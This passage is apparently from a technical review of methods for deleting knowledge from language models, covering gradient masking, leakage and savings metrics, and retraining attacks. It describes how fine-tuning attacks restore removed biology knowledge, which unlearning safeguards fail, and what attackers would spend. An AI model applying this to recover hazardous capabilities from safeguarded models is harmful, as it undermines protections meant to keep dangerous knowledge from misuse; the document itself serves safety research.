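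Measuring how much virology the deletion removed would require the loss of a filtered reference model after the same retraining. If that loss were 0.12 above the starting value, a gap of 0.1 would mean that the ablated model had lost most of what it had learned from the virology papers. If it were 1.0 above, the ablated model would have kept or quickly regained nearly everything. Cloud and colleagues trained such a reference model for the stories but reported none for virology. Their result is compatible with routing having a small effect on how easily the model relearns virology, but it gives no good reason to think that the remaining parameters lacked knowledge of the subject.

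## Removing Spanish: leakage counted in training tokens

Cloud and colleagues had no reference model for virology. In a later study, Shilov and colleagues trained a series of ordinary models for comparison, each on a different amount of forget data, and used them to express leakage as a number of training tokens. For the forget data, they had a language model translate all of TinyStories, a collection of simple English children's stories, into Spanish. The English version has 466 million tokens and the Spanish version has 718 million. They trained their largest model, which has 64 million parameters in 12 layers, for one pass over both versions.

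A language is convenient forget data because it is clear which stories are written in it. The researchers could, for example, hide the labels of exactly 20 percent of the Spanish stories and know how many Spanish tokens had trained the model without a mask.

### Which weights each story trains

The method is called selective gradient masking. In every layer of the 64-million-parameter model, the designated weights are those of one attention head out of 32 and 64 MLP neurons out of 2,048. Together they come to about 1.2 million weights, or less than 2 percent of the model. The treatment of a story depends on its label:

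| Story | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled Spanish | Whole network | Designated weights and embeddings |
| Labeled English | Designated weights set to zero | All others |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All |

Shilov and colleagues labeled only a quarter of the English stories and put the rest in the unlabeled group. To imitate a classifier that misses some of the forget data, they also moved a chosen share of the Spanish stories into that group. After training, they permanently set the designated weights to zero.

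### Masking weights instead of activations

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, which lets some forget data through. The equations of an MLP block show how. The block turns its input *x* into hidden activations *h*, one per neuron, and then into an output *y*:

$$h = \phi(xW_1 + b_1), \qquad y = hW_2 + b_2$$

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each neuron has one column of *W*<sub>1</sub>, which determines when it is active, and one row of *W*<sub>2</sub>, which determines what it then adds to the output. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, the gradients for the two matrices are

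$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2} = h^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = x^\top\left[(gW_2^\top) \odot \phi'(xW_1 + b_1)\right]$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor *gW*<sub>2</sub><sup>⊤</sup> is the gradient of the activations. Setting it to zero for the non-designated neurons stops their columns of *W*<sub>1</sub> from learning. But the factor does not appear in the gradient for *W*<sub>2</sub>, so their rows there go on learning from every forget example. A neuron that is active in stories about dogs could still learn to make "perro" more likely. The attention block has the same gap, because its output projection (the matrix that combines the results of the heads) also comes after the mask.

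The masked factor also carries the error signal back to earlier layers. If a mask blocks 1,984 of 2,048 neurons, the designated weights in those layers lose most of the signal that would have reached them through the MLP block. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems because it masks the weights' own gradients after backpropagation has finished.

The method beat the version of Cloud and colleagues on both retain and forget loss at every share of unlabeled Spanish tested. It was also much more robust to missing labels than filtering was. A filtered model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly once even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, while the masked models' loss fell slowly.

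The masks made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1 percent of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the masked model finished with about the same English loss as a filtered model had reached after 80 percent of its training. But at any given English loss, the masked model had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model, so general damage does not explain its high Spanish loss. Its final Spanish loss was almost equal to that of a model that had seen no Spanish.

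Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the simulated classifier mistook English for Spanish. Masking had the largest advantage when the classifier found between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish. Filtering matched masking on forgetting only when the classifier found all the Spanish. Masking hurt English performance most when the classifier was good.

### Routes that stay open

Even without labeling errors, a mask protects only the weights it covers. Shilov and colleagues tested masks that covered fewer weights, using a model trained on Wikipedia with biology as the forget data. One variant left the output projections of the attention and MLP blocks unmasked, which make up five twelfths of the weights in those blocks. This variant had a better retain loss than the full method, but at any given retain loss it kept more biology knowledge than both the full method and the filtered models,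 so it lost the full method's advantage over filtering.

Two other variants are harder to interpret. One used the activation-gradient masks of Cloud and colleagues, which still let forget data update the projections and whole layers. At a given retain loss, it forgot about as much as a model trained with biology articles filtered out. But it had learned far less overall, with final losses about the same as the filtered model's a fifth of the way through training, so it may have had little biology to leak. The other variant switched off the non-designated activations on forget data. It had a similar trade-off between forgetting and retain loss, and its learning was less delayed.

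Another variant masked only the first matrix of each MLP block and left the whole attention block unmasked. It also did worse than filtering. Shilov and colleagues note that it closely resembles a method that Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) designed in *Memorization Sinks* to let a model learn from repeated documents without being able to recite them.

In that method, 70 percent of the neurons in each MLP block are shared and always active. The rest form a pool of "sinks". Every document has an identifier that switches on the same 30 percent of the pool each time the document appears, and training on the document updates all active neurons. Details of one document tend to fade from the shared neurons because training on other documents overwrites them. The sinks for that document are active less often, so they keep the details. Developers delete the whole pool after training.

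Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 stories once and another 100 stories 128 times each. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the sinks deleted, the loss was about two thirds of what it would be without memorization, so some memorization remained. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new stories. The method still worked when up to 10 percent of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked less well at 50 percent. Ghosal and colleagues left attempts to extract the deleted text to future research. According to Roland and colleagues, a 2026 successor uses sparse masks to make many individual facts removable.

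The poor result on biology does not count against memorization sinks on the task they were designed for. Their shared neurons are supposed to learn general patterns from the repeated stories. A developer who wants to remove Spanish needs to prevent this, because the general patterns in Spanish stories include the language itself.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried plain gradient masking, in which repeated stories updated one group of neurons and all other stories updated the rest. The resulting model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the first group made its predictions even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Both groups had been active on every story, so the remaining neurons had come to depend on the output of the deleted ones. Selective gradient masking counters this dependence by switching off the designated weights when the model trains on text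 labeled as English.

The embeddings are another open route. An embedding is the vector that represents a token, and in these models the same vectors are used to read the input and to score possible next tokens. Many tokens occur only in the Spanish stories, so Shilov and colleagues let all text train the embeddings, and the deletion leaves them in place. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, they make up 25.7 million parameters, or 40 percent of the largest model. (The normalization layers also learn from everything, but they are tiny.)

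One of the biology models had unmasked embeddings, unmasked MLP projections and four times as many designated neurons. After deletion, its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 12 percent of the full compute, compared with about 5 percent for a filtered model and 1 percent for the fully masked one. More biology knowledge had evidently survived, but because the embeddings and MLP projections were both unmasked, this test cannot show how much came through the embeddings.

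A developer might open these routes because strict masks hinder learning. Before deletion, the fully masked model's loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute, compared with 70 percent for the relaxed version. Its poor performance on biology after deletion was therefore partly due to never having learned the subject well.

### The leakage ratio

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that relates the number of Spanish tokens in training to the loss on new Spanish stories. They then took the loss of a masked model after deletion and looked up the amount of Spanish that gives an ordinary model the same loss. The ratio is

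$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|D^{\text{forget}}_{\text{standard}}|}{|D^{\text{forget}}_{\text{unlabeled}}|} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \ell(\theta_{\text{masked}}) = \ell(\theta_{\text{standard}})$$

The numerator is the amount of forget data used to train the matching ordinary model, and the denominator is the amount of unlabeled forget data used to train the masked model. The two ℓ terms are the losses on forget data of the masked model after deletion and of the ordinary model. Both models train on the same retain data. Finding an exact match would take too many training runs, so the researchers interpolated between the two nearest ordinary models.

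In their main example, 20 percent of the Spanish text was unlabeled, which is 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model's loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or roughly 2,800 stories. The leakage ratio is therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For the largest model, the ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabeled share rose to 40 percent. At that share, 287 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. Judging by its loss, the model learned no more from them than an ordinary model would from about 5.7 million.

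A filtered model's ratio is always 1, because it trains on the unlabeled Spanish text in the ordinary way and so is the ordinary model that the definition compares it to. To match the masked model in the main example, a filter would therefore have to catch 99.87 percent of the 718 million Spanish tokens, letting through only 965,000. The classifier used with the masks caught 80 percent.

### Smaller ratios in larger models

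Shilov and colleagues repeated the measurement with models of about 8, 18 and 34 million parameters, each trained on an amount of text suited to its size. Larger models leaked less at every share of unlabeled Spanish. The designated region had the same number of heads and neurons in every model, so it made up a smaller part of the larger ones, and its relative size cannot explain the improvement. The trend is encouraging because research on data poisoning found that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If the same were true of forget documents that filters miss, filters would have to become more accurate as models grow.

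But the mask also covered more of the larger models. All four sizes used the same vocabulary, and embeddings take up most of a small model. Their share of the parameters can be worked out from the published dimensions:

| Model | Length of each embedding | Embeddings as share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 128 | 83% |
| 18 million | 256 | 72% |
| 34 million | 384 | 57% |
| 64 million | 512 | 40% |

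In the smallest model, labeled Spanish text could change more than four fifths of the parameters, and deletion removed none of these. Some of the trend may arise because the unmasked share of parameters shrinks as models grow, and not because the mask localizes better. Embeddings are a small part of a model with billions of parameters, so this source of improvement would eventually run out. Repeating the measurement with the embeddings masked, or with a vocabulary that grows in proportion to the model, would separate the two explanations.

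### What the ratio cannot register

The ratio is calculated entirely from the model's outputs after deletion, so it doesn't detect suppressed knowledge. Suppose a developer takes an ordinary model trained on all 718 million Spanish tokens and uses post-hoc unlearning to raise its loss on Spanish to that of a model trained on none. The ratio would be zero, even if a little fine-tuning could fully restore the model's Spanish. The bilingual model that Lee and colleagues trained to suppress its Korean is a similar case.

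The embeddings make this a practical concern for the Spanish experiment. The vector for a Spanish word may encode that the word is a verb, or that it appears in the same contexts as "run". The rest of the ablated network may be unable to use that information until someone retrains it. Shilov and colleagues ran their retraining attack on the biology models, where the embeddings were masked, but not on the Spanish models. One could extend the ratio by giving the ablated model and every ordinary model on the curve the same brief training in Spanish, then comparing their losses. Knowledge that was only suppressed would then raise the ratio.

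Dividing by the number of unlabeled tokens also assumes that they are the only source of leakage. In the main example, the embeddings also learned from 574 million labeled Spanish tokens, and the 965,000 includes any effect of this on the outputs. If labeled text contributed the equivalent of 300,000 tokens and unlabeled text leaked at a true rate of 0.005, the ratio would be 0.007 with 144 million unlabeled tokens and 0.048 with 7 million, although the masks would work equally well in both cases. If every Spanish story had a label, the ratio would be undefined because its denominator would be zero, but the leakage through the embeddings would remain.

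The ratio is probably too low, for two reasons. First, Shilov and colleagues omitted their usual correction for tokens that deletion makes extremely improbable, to keep the comparison between model sizes simple. This would inflate only the masked model's loss, because the ordinary models on the curve had nothing deleted, and a higher loss corresponds to fewer tokens. Second, general damage to the masked model would also lower the ratio. The comparison holds the English training data constant but not the resulting skill at English, so a masked model that is somewhat worse at predicting any text will look as if it has read less Spanish.

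A model with a ratio of 0.007 can still know a noticeable amount of Spanish, because the first stories in a new language teach much more than later ones. If every tenfold increase in Spanish text lowered the loss by the same amount, going from 10,000 tokens to 965,000 would bring nearly half of the improvement available between 10,000 and 144 million. The ratio measures a model's knowledge by the amount of text needed to learn it, which is useful for comparing methods, but a ratio of 0.007 doesn't mean that the model kept 0.7 percent of what the unlabeled stories taught.

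### Where unlabeled Spanish sends its gradients

The low leakage is evidence for absorption. A filtered model and a masked model can train on the same 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens, which can update every weight in both models. The masked model also has a region that has already specialized in Spanish through labeled stories. After that region is removed, the remaining weights predict Spanish as if they had been trained on less than a hundredth of the unlabeled text. Suppression, damage and the missing correction may account for some of this, but leakage is still far below 1.

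Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism by measuring gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without any masks, and computed for each story the relative gradient norm

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

separately for the designated and the non-designated weights. This is the size of the gradient compared with the size of the weights. For Spanish stories, it was larger in the designated weights. For English stories, it was larger in the others. The designated weights also received much stronger gradients from Spanish than from English, as they should if specialization reinforces itself.

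The non-designated weights showed a much smaller difference, with gradients only slightly stronger for English than for Spanish. This comparison matters most for leakage, because absorption is supposed to keep these weights from learning from unlabeled Spanish, and it is the weakest result. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that it fits poorly with the small effect of unlabeled text on the forget loss. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. A hundred steps of equal length in the same direction move a weight vector ten times as far as a hundred steps in random directions typically do. If the Spanish gradients in the non-designated weights mostly cancel out, these weights could receive strong gradients and still learn little Spanish, but nobody has yet measured whether the gradients cancel.

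Dividing the gradient by the size of the weights also makes the designated region look more important than it is. The attention and MLP blocks have about 31 times as many non-designated weights as designated ones, so if the weights are similar in size, the norm of the non-designated group is about 5.6 times as large. If the designated region's relative gradient were three times that of the non-designated group, its absolute gradient would be only about half as large.

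Another limitation is that the measurement was taken at the end of training, when the model had already learned Spanish in the designated region with labels that were never wrong. Most leakage would presumably occur earlier, while the whole network is still learning the language and unlabeled stories can train any part of it. Tracking the gradients throughout a run with missing labels would test the explanation more directly.

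Later studies have not settled the matter. Roland and colleagues attribute their results with missing labels to absorption but leave open whether direct investigation would support this explanation. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of gradient norms in exploratory experiments with small models.

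## Removing biology: how many steps of retraining bring it back

Shilov and colleagues retrained a second set of models on biology, the subject they had removed, to look for hidden knowledge that the leakage ratio can't detect. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology articles as well as a model that had learned biology normally.

The model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's own topic classifier assigned each article one topic. The articles labeled biology, 3.7 percent of the text, were the forget data, meaning the text whose knowledge was to be removed. In each of the 16 layers, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were designated for biology. Selective gradient masking kept the biology articles from changing any other weights, including the embeddings. Because the labels applied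 to whole articles, a passage about finches in a biography of a naturalist could still train the rest of the network.

Three models of the same size served as comparisons. The first was trained without articles classified as biology (the weak filter). The second was trained without biology articles or articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment (the strict filter). The third was trained on everything and was then modified with RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on the text it is meant to forget.

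In the relearning attack, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of each model on an equal mixture of forget and retain text, with about 260,000 forget tokens per step. They counted the steps each model took to reach the biology loss of an ordinary model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Model | Steps to reach the threshold | Forget tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
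| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The biology articles total roughly 137 million tokens, so the masked model had to train on the equivalent of two thirds of them before it caught up, and the RMU model on about a tenth. All four step counts are multiples of 25, so the team may have measured the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the gap between the weak filter and the masked model is the smallest the test could detect.

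### Savings

A step count means little without knowing how many steps a model that never had the knowledge would need. Psychologists faced a similar problem in measuring human memory. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorized lists of nonsense syllables, proposed measuring what a person retains by the time it saves in relearning:

$$\text{savings} = \frac{L - L_t}{L}$$

Here *L* is the time it takes to learn a list to some criterion, such as one perfect recitation, and *L<sub>t</sub>* is the time it takes to relearn the list after a delay *t*. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Learning a list took 30.8 repetitions on average and relearning it 20 minutes later took 16.3, a savings of 47 percent. With a delay of 31 days, learning took 29.4 repetitions and relearning took 28.2, a savings of 4 percent.

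For a network, the original learning time can be taken from a filtered model, which is learning the subject for the first time. With the strict filter as the reference, the RMU model's savings are (350 − 50)/350, or 86 percent. The weak filter's savings are 7 percent and the masked model's are zero, so by this measure the masked model gained nothing from training on the labeled biology articles. The RMU model needed 86 percent fewer retraining steps than the reference, but this doesn't mean it kept 86 percent of its biology knowledge.

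Unlearning researchers already use a similar score. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which divides an unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model retrained without the data. Relearning time is how long a model takes to come within a set margin of the original accuracy. An index near 1 indicates effective unlearning. The index equals 1 minus the savings, so the RMU model would score 0.14.

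### How the score depends on the test

The choice of threshold matters more for networks than it did for Ebbinghaus. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings do not depend on the criterion if memory strength grows in proportion to study time. Suppose a learner keeps 40 percent of the memory strength after a day. A list that took 30 minutes to learn then takes 18 to relearn. If the learner had studied it for 60 minutes to meet a stricter criterion, relearning it to that criterion would take 36, so the savings are 40 percent in both cases.

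This proof doesn't carry over to a relearning attack. A network's loss usually falls fast at first and then more slowly, so equal amounts of training don't bring equal improvement. The design also differs, because a learner who studies to a stricter criterion retains more a day later, whereas the threshold researchers pick doesn't change how much knowledge remains in an ablated network. Suppose that knowledge gives the network a head start of 25 steps. That is a savings of 7 percent if the reference model needs 350 steps to reach the threshold, but 25 percent if it needs only 100. An easier threshold would therefore make small remnants easier to detect.

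The results for biology also depend on the threshold. For the first 150 steps of the attack, the masked model had a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered one. A threshold that both models crossed in that period would have given the masked model negative savings instead of zero.

The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, can change the score too. In the simplest theory of gradient descent, halving the rate doubles every model's step count and leaves the savings unchanged. But different models may relearn fastest at different rates, so a method can look resistant because the attack used a poor rate for that model. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that several well-known unlearning methods all failed to prevent relearning once the attacks covered enough learning rates. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning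 Convergence Delay* (2026), which scores image classifiers by how slowly they relearn, treats the learning rate as a setting to tune because it affects the score's sensitivity and the amount of computing required.

Shilov and colleagues don't report the learning rate of their attack. This hardly matters for RMU, since a better rate could only make its recovery faster. But the tie between masking and strict filtering might not hold if an attacker used the best rate for each model.

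The mixture of data also affects the result. Without the retain text, each step could have included twice as many forget tokens, so token counts are easier to compare across experiments than step counts. Retain text can also help repair a damaged model while it relearns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies attacks that fine-tune a model on harmless text containing none of the target material. This can revive knowledge that was suppressed in an unlearned model, but it should not teach that knowledge to a retrained one. If the retrained model never reaches the threshold, the savings approach 100 percent for any model that does.

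The score depends on the reference model. With the weak filter as the reference, RMU's savings are 85 percent, and both the strict filter and the masked model have savings of −8 percent. The weak filter is the better standard for judging the mask because it excluded exactly the articles that the mask was meant to confine. The strict filter's negative score makes sense because that model trained on less biology than the reference did. The masked model's negative score could mean that its designated weights had absorbed some of the biology in unlabeled articles, but chance variation or general damage to the model could also explain it.

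### Is the masked model just damaged?

A damaged model may relearn slowly whatever it knows. Shilov and colleagues made several checks for this.

One possibility is that the deletion had merely made certain words extremely improbable. Suppose it cut the probability of "enzyme" from one in a thousand to one in a million wherever the word occurs. The loss on that word would rise by ln 1,000, or 6.9, although the model might still know what enzymes do. Their usual correction for this, one adjustment per vocabulary item, minimizes

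$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

where the two terms are the forget and retain losses. The adjustment can make "enzyme" more likely in general, but it can't teach the model where the word belongs. The weight of 100 prevents the correction from improving predictions about biology at the expense of other subjects. They gave the filtered models the same correction, although fitting it requires some biology text.

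They also looked at the loss on each token, since an average can hide an uneven pattern. If nine tenths of the tokens had a loss of 3 and the rest a loss of 13, the average would be 4, but most of the text would still be fairly easy to predict. In the masked model, the loss was moderately higher across many biology tokens, with no surge of extreme values. This rules out a failure confined to a few words, but not general damage, which would also raise the loss on many tokens.

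To measure general damage, they converted losses into amounts of computing. They trained four ordinary models, with between 34 and 254 million parameters, and fitted the curve

$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

where *C* is the training compute, ℓ is the resulting loss, and α and β are constants. On culture, geography, history and society, the masked model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 percent less compute. (Shilov and colleagues give this cost as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others.) The filtered models did better than the ordinary one, as if it had trained with 10 percent more compute for the weak filter and 15 percent more for the strict one. They had spent the same training budget on the articles that remained, so they had read more about these subjects.

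The masked model therefore started the attack with less general ability than the filtered models it matched. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues ran the same attack on versions of the filtered models saved before the end of the 9,689-step training run. They used the weakly filtered model from step 8,500 and the strictly filtered one from step 8,000, both of which had slightly higher losses on general subjects than the finished masked model.

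The masked model reached the threshold in about as many steps as the unfinished model with the weak filter. Its early lead over the strict filter shrank from about 150 steps to about 100. Some of masking's apparent advantage in the first comparison may have come from weaker general ability, but the masked model still relearned about as slowly as a filtered model of similar ability. This slow relearning is much stronger evidence that the biology knowledge was removed than a high loss right after deletion.

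The masked model's biology loss at first fell faster than that of the unfinished, weakly filtered model, and the two curves converged only later. Shilov and colleagues take the faster initial drop as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially. They think it removed a substantial part more deeply, because the masked model's loss stayed high well into the attack.

Another limitation of the comparison is that Shilov and colleagues matched the models on general subjects but not on those closest to biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the finished masked model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 38 percent less compute. The figure was 7 percent for the weakly filtered model and 67 percent for the strictly filtered one. A model that knows less chemistry will probably take longer to learn biochemistry, so the masked model could have kept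 some biology and still needed as many retraining steps as the weakly filtered one.

An unfinished model may also differ from one that has lost part of its network, because its weights have never been adjusted to make up for a deletion. A closer control would be a filtered model in which a designated region of the same size had learned another subject. Deleting that region before teaching the model biology would show how much the deletion itself slows learning.

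Xiao and colleagues matched models differently, because the rise in accuracy during an attack is hard to interpret when models start from different levels. To compare two versions of an unlearning method, they saved each model after every epoch, stopping once its loss on ordinary Wikipedia text reached a set limit. They then attacked every saved model and compared pairs that had nearly the same accuracy on the forget questions before the attack. The version that worked on minor components still recovered less on both datasets. This design controls for the starting point and general ability, but it doesn't show whether either version matches a model that never learned the material.

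### When apparent resistance is collapse

Any damage in the Wikipedia experiment was mild, whereas some of the models attacked in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* had collapsed. In that paper, Ataee and Triantafillou detect collapse by measuring how strongly each parameter affects the loss on different kinds of text. For parameter θ<sub>i</sub> and a collection of texts *C*, they compute the average squared gradient:

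$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

They measure this before and after unlearning and express the overall change as a percentage of the original value. They use hazardous text from the forget data, text on neighboring subjects that the model should still know, and ordinary Wikipedia text. If unlearning is well targeted, the change should be largest on the hazardous text and small on the other two.

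The table groups the 11 attacked versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the accuracy each version regained on questions about biological and cyber weapons after the same limited amount of retraining.

| Unlearning methods | Change on forget text | Change on ordinary text | Accuracy regained, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2 to 0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
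| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1 to 7.6% | 0.2 to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| GA, GD, LoKU+FILA | 2.8 to 14.2% | 11.4 to 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

The models in the first and last rows regained almost nothing, for opposite reasons. ATU, RSV and Obliviate had hardly changed the model, so it had little to regain. GA, GD and LoKU+FILA had damaged it so badly that its perplexity on ordinary text (*e* raised to the power of the loss) had risen by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000.

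Low recovery can therefore mean that unlearning removed nothing, that the model had collapsed, or that the knowledge was gone. Accuracy right after unlearning shows whether the first explanation holds, and loss on ordinary text shows whether the second does. In the Wikipedia experiment, the masked model had a high loss on biology after deletion, but its loss on general subjects was close to an ordinary model's, so neither of the first two explanations accounts for its slow relearning.

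Ataee and Triantafillou's measure can't confirm that knowledge is gone because, as they point out, the gradients might change because of removal, suppression or the model processing the text in a new way. They also had no comparison model trained without the hazardous material, so some of the recovery of 5.9 to 30.2 points could be new learning.

### Filtered models under long retraining

All of these comparisons assume that a model trained on filtered data shows how slowly a model learns a subject it really doesn't know. In the largest test of that assumption, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons.

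The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strong version discarded all flagged documents, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. The weak version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it used a small language model to classify the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. Even when this model was used throughout training, filtering added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

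O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology relevant to weapons. Scores on such questions can overstate a model's knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. They therefore left out questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a separate test, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer on its own, without showing it the options together.

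| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

When the filtered models could not compare the answer options, they scored little or no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. They lost little on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

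They also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because they had seen fewer biology questions in this format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice texts that contained no flagged terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the biology questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. This control is useful for any attack that trains a model on test questions.

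O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the filtered topics. The filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. According to the summary of *Deep Ignorance* by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, this is all the team means by calling the filtered models tamper-resistant. EleutherAI doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data.

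A model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations on forget text, returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of the same training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that filtering resisted the attack more than ten times as long as earlier post-hoc safeguards did. The filtered models never reached the threshold, so the data give only a lower limit for the savings. If a safeguarded model reaches the threshold within 1,000 steps and the reference model still has not reached it after 10,000, the savings are above 90 percent.

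Each of the attack's 10,000 steps used only about 33,000 tokens. Measured in forget tokens, the whole attack was equivalent to fewer than 1,200 steps of Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, or a little over three times as much text as their strictly filtered model needed to reach its threshold in 350 steps. O'Brien and colleagues' models did not reach their threshold, but the two results don't conflict. Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model predicted articles of the same kind as those in the attack, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, many of which a model might not learn from two passes through the papers. The models also differed greatly in size.

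Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. This distinguished missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge even more clearly. Mixing such text into the attack on forget data did not make that attack more effective.

For someone who wants to misuse a published model, the main obstacle may be getting good training text on a dangerous subject rather than running enough retraining steps. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. By contrast, creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, although the material is only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Relearning speed measured in forget tokens therefore better reflects what an attacker would have to spend. But each measurement covers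 only one attack, and a better attack might need less data.

### What ignorant models can do with a text in front of them

A filtered model can still use facts given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the removed papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance, because filtering had kept them from learning the facts. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

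The models with circuit breaking often failed even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts the processing of any text on the subject. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave it the same protection. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

A model that can search the web may find the facts that were deleted from it, which limits what deletion can achieve. Shilov and colleagues expect their ablated models to have this weakness.

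The same test could help show whether the deletion removed a model's biology knowledge or damaged its ability to process biology text. If an ablated model fails biology questions on its own but answers them when given an abstract, it can still process biology text and probably lacks the facts. If it fails both ways, the deletion may have damaged its ability to read or to handle the subject, and slow relearning would be weak evidence that the facts are gone. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful results on tests such as WMDP, so this check would require masked models large enough to answer questions.

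## Removable modules for four technical fields, up to 5 billion parameters

Shilov and colleagues removed one subject from a model with 254 million parameters. A developer with several kinds of customers would want to remove different subjects for each kind without training a separate model. Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each sensitive field gets its own small module, and the developer can delete any combination of modules after a single training run.

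The main experiments use a model with 800 million parameters and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a niche language that stands in for specialized code. Each field has about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training data. The other 16 billion tokens are web pages, code in other languages, and general scientific papers. The team included the papers so that a model trained without the four fields would still learn what a scientific paper looks like. Otherwise, a high loss on virology papers might only reflect unfamiliar formatting.

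### Which parts run and which parts learn

The rest of the network, called the core, is an ordinary transformer with 24 layers. Each layer's MLP block has 6,400 neurons, and each field adds 640 more to every block. A field's added neurons form its module, which has about 49 million designated parameters. The label on each batch of text determines how the network handles it:

| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
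|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, plus one random module in a fifth of batches | Core, every time |
| Text from one field | Core and that field's module | Module every time, core about half the time |
| Unlabeled text | Everything | Everything |

A random module sometimes runs on general text so that the core will work well whichever modules the developer later keeps.

### The compute ratio

Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, so a loss on virology papers is hard to compare with a loss on Lisp code. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a share of a training run. They train a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size, on all the data and measure its loss on each field about 100 times along the way. They then fit a curve to these measurements:

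$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here *s* is the training step, and *A*, *s*<sub>0</sub> and α are constants fitted separately for each field. Inverting the curve gives the step at which the baseline reached a given loss. The compute ratio divides that step by the corresponding one for the baseline's final loss:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

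A model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts the field as well as the baseline did halfway through its training. Suppose *s*<sub>0</sub> is 0, α is 0.1, and the baseline finishes with a loss of 2.50 on virology. If an ablated model has a loss of 2.68, its ratio is

$$\left(\frac{2.50}{2.68}\right)^{10} \approx 0.50$$

In this example, the typical probability of the right token is only about 16 percent lower than the baseline's, so halving the ratio doesn't mean halving the model's knowledge.

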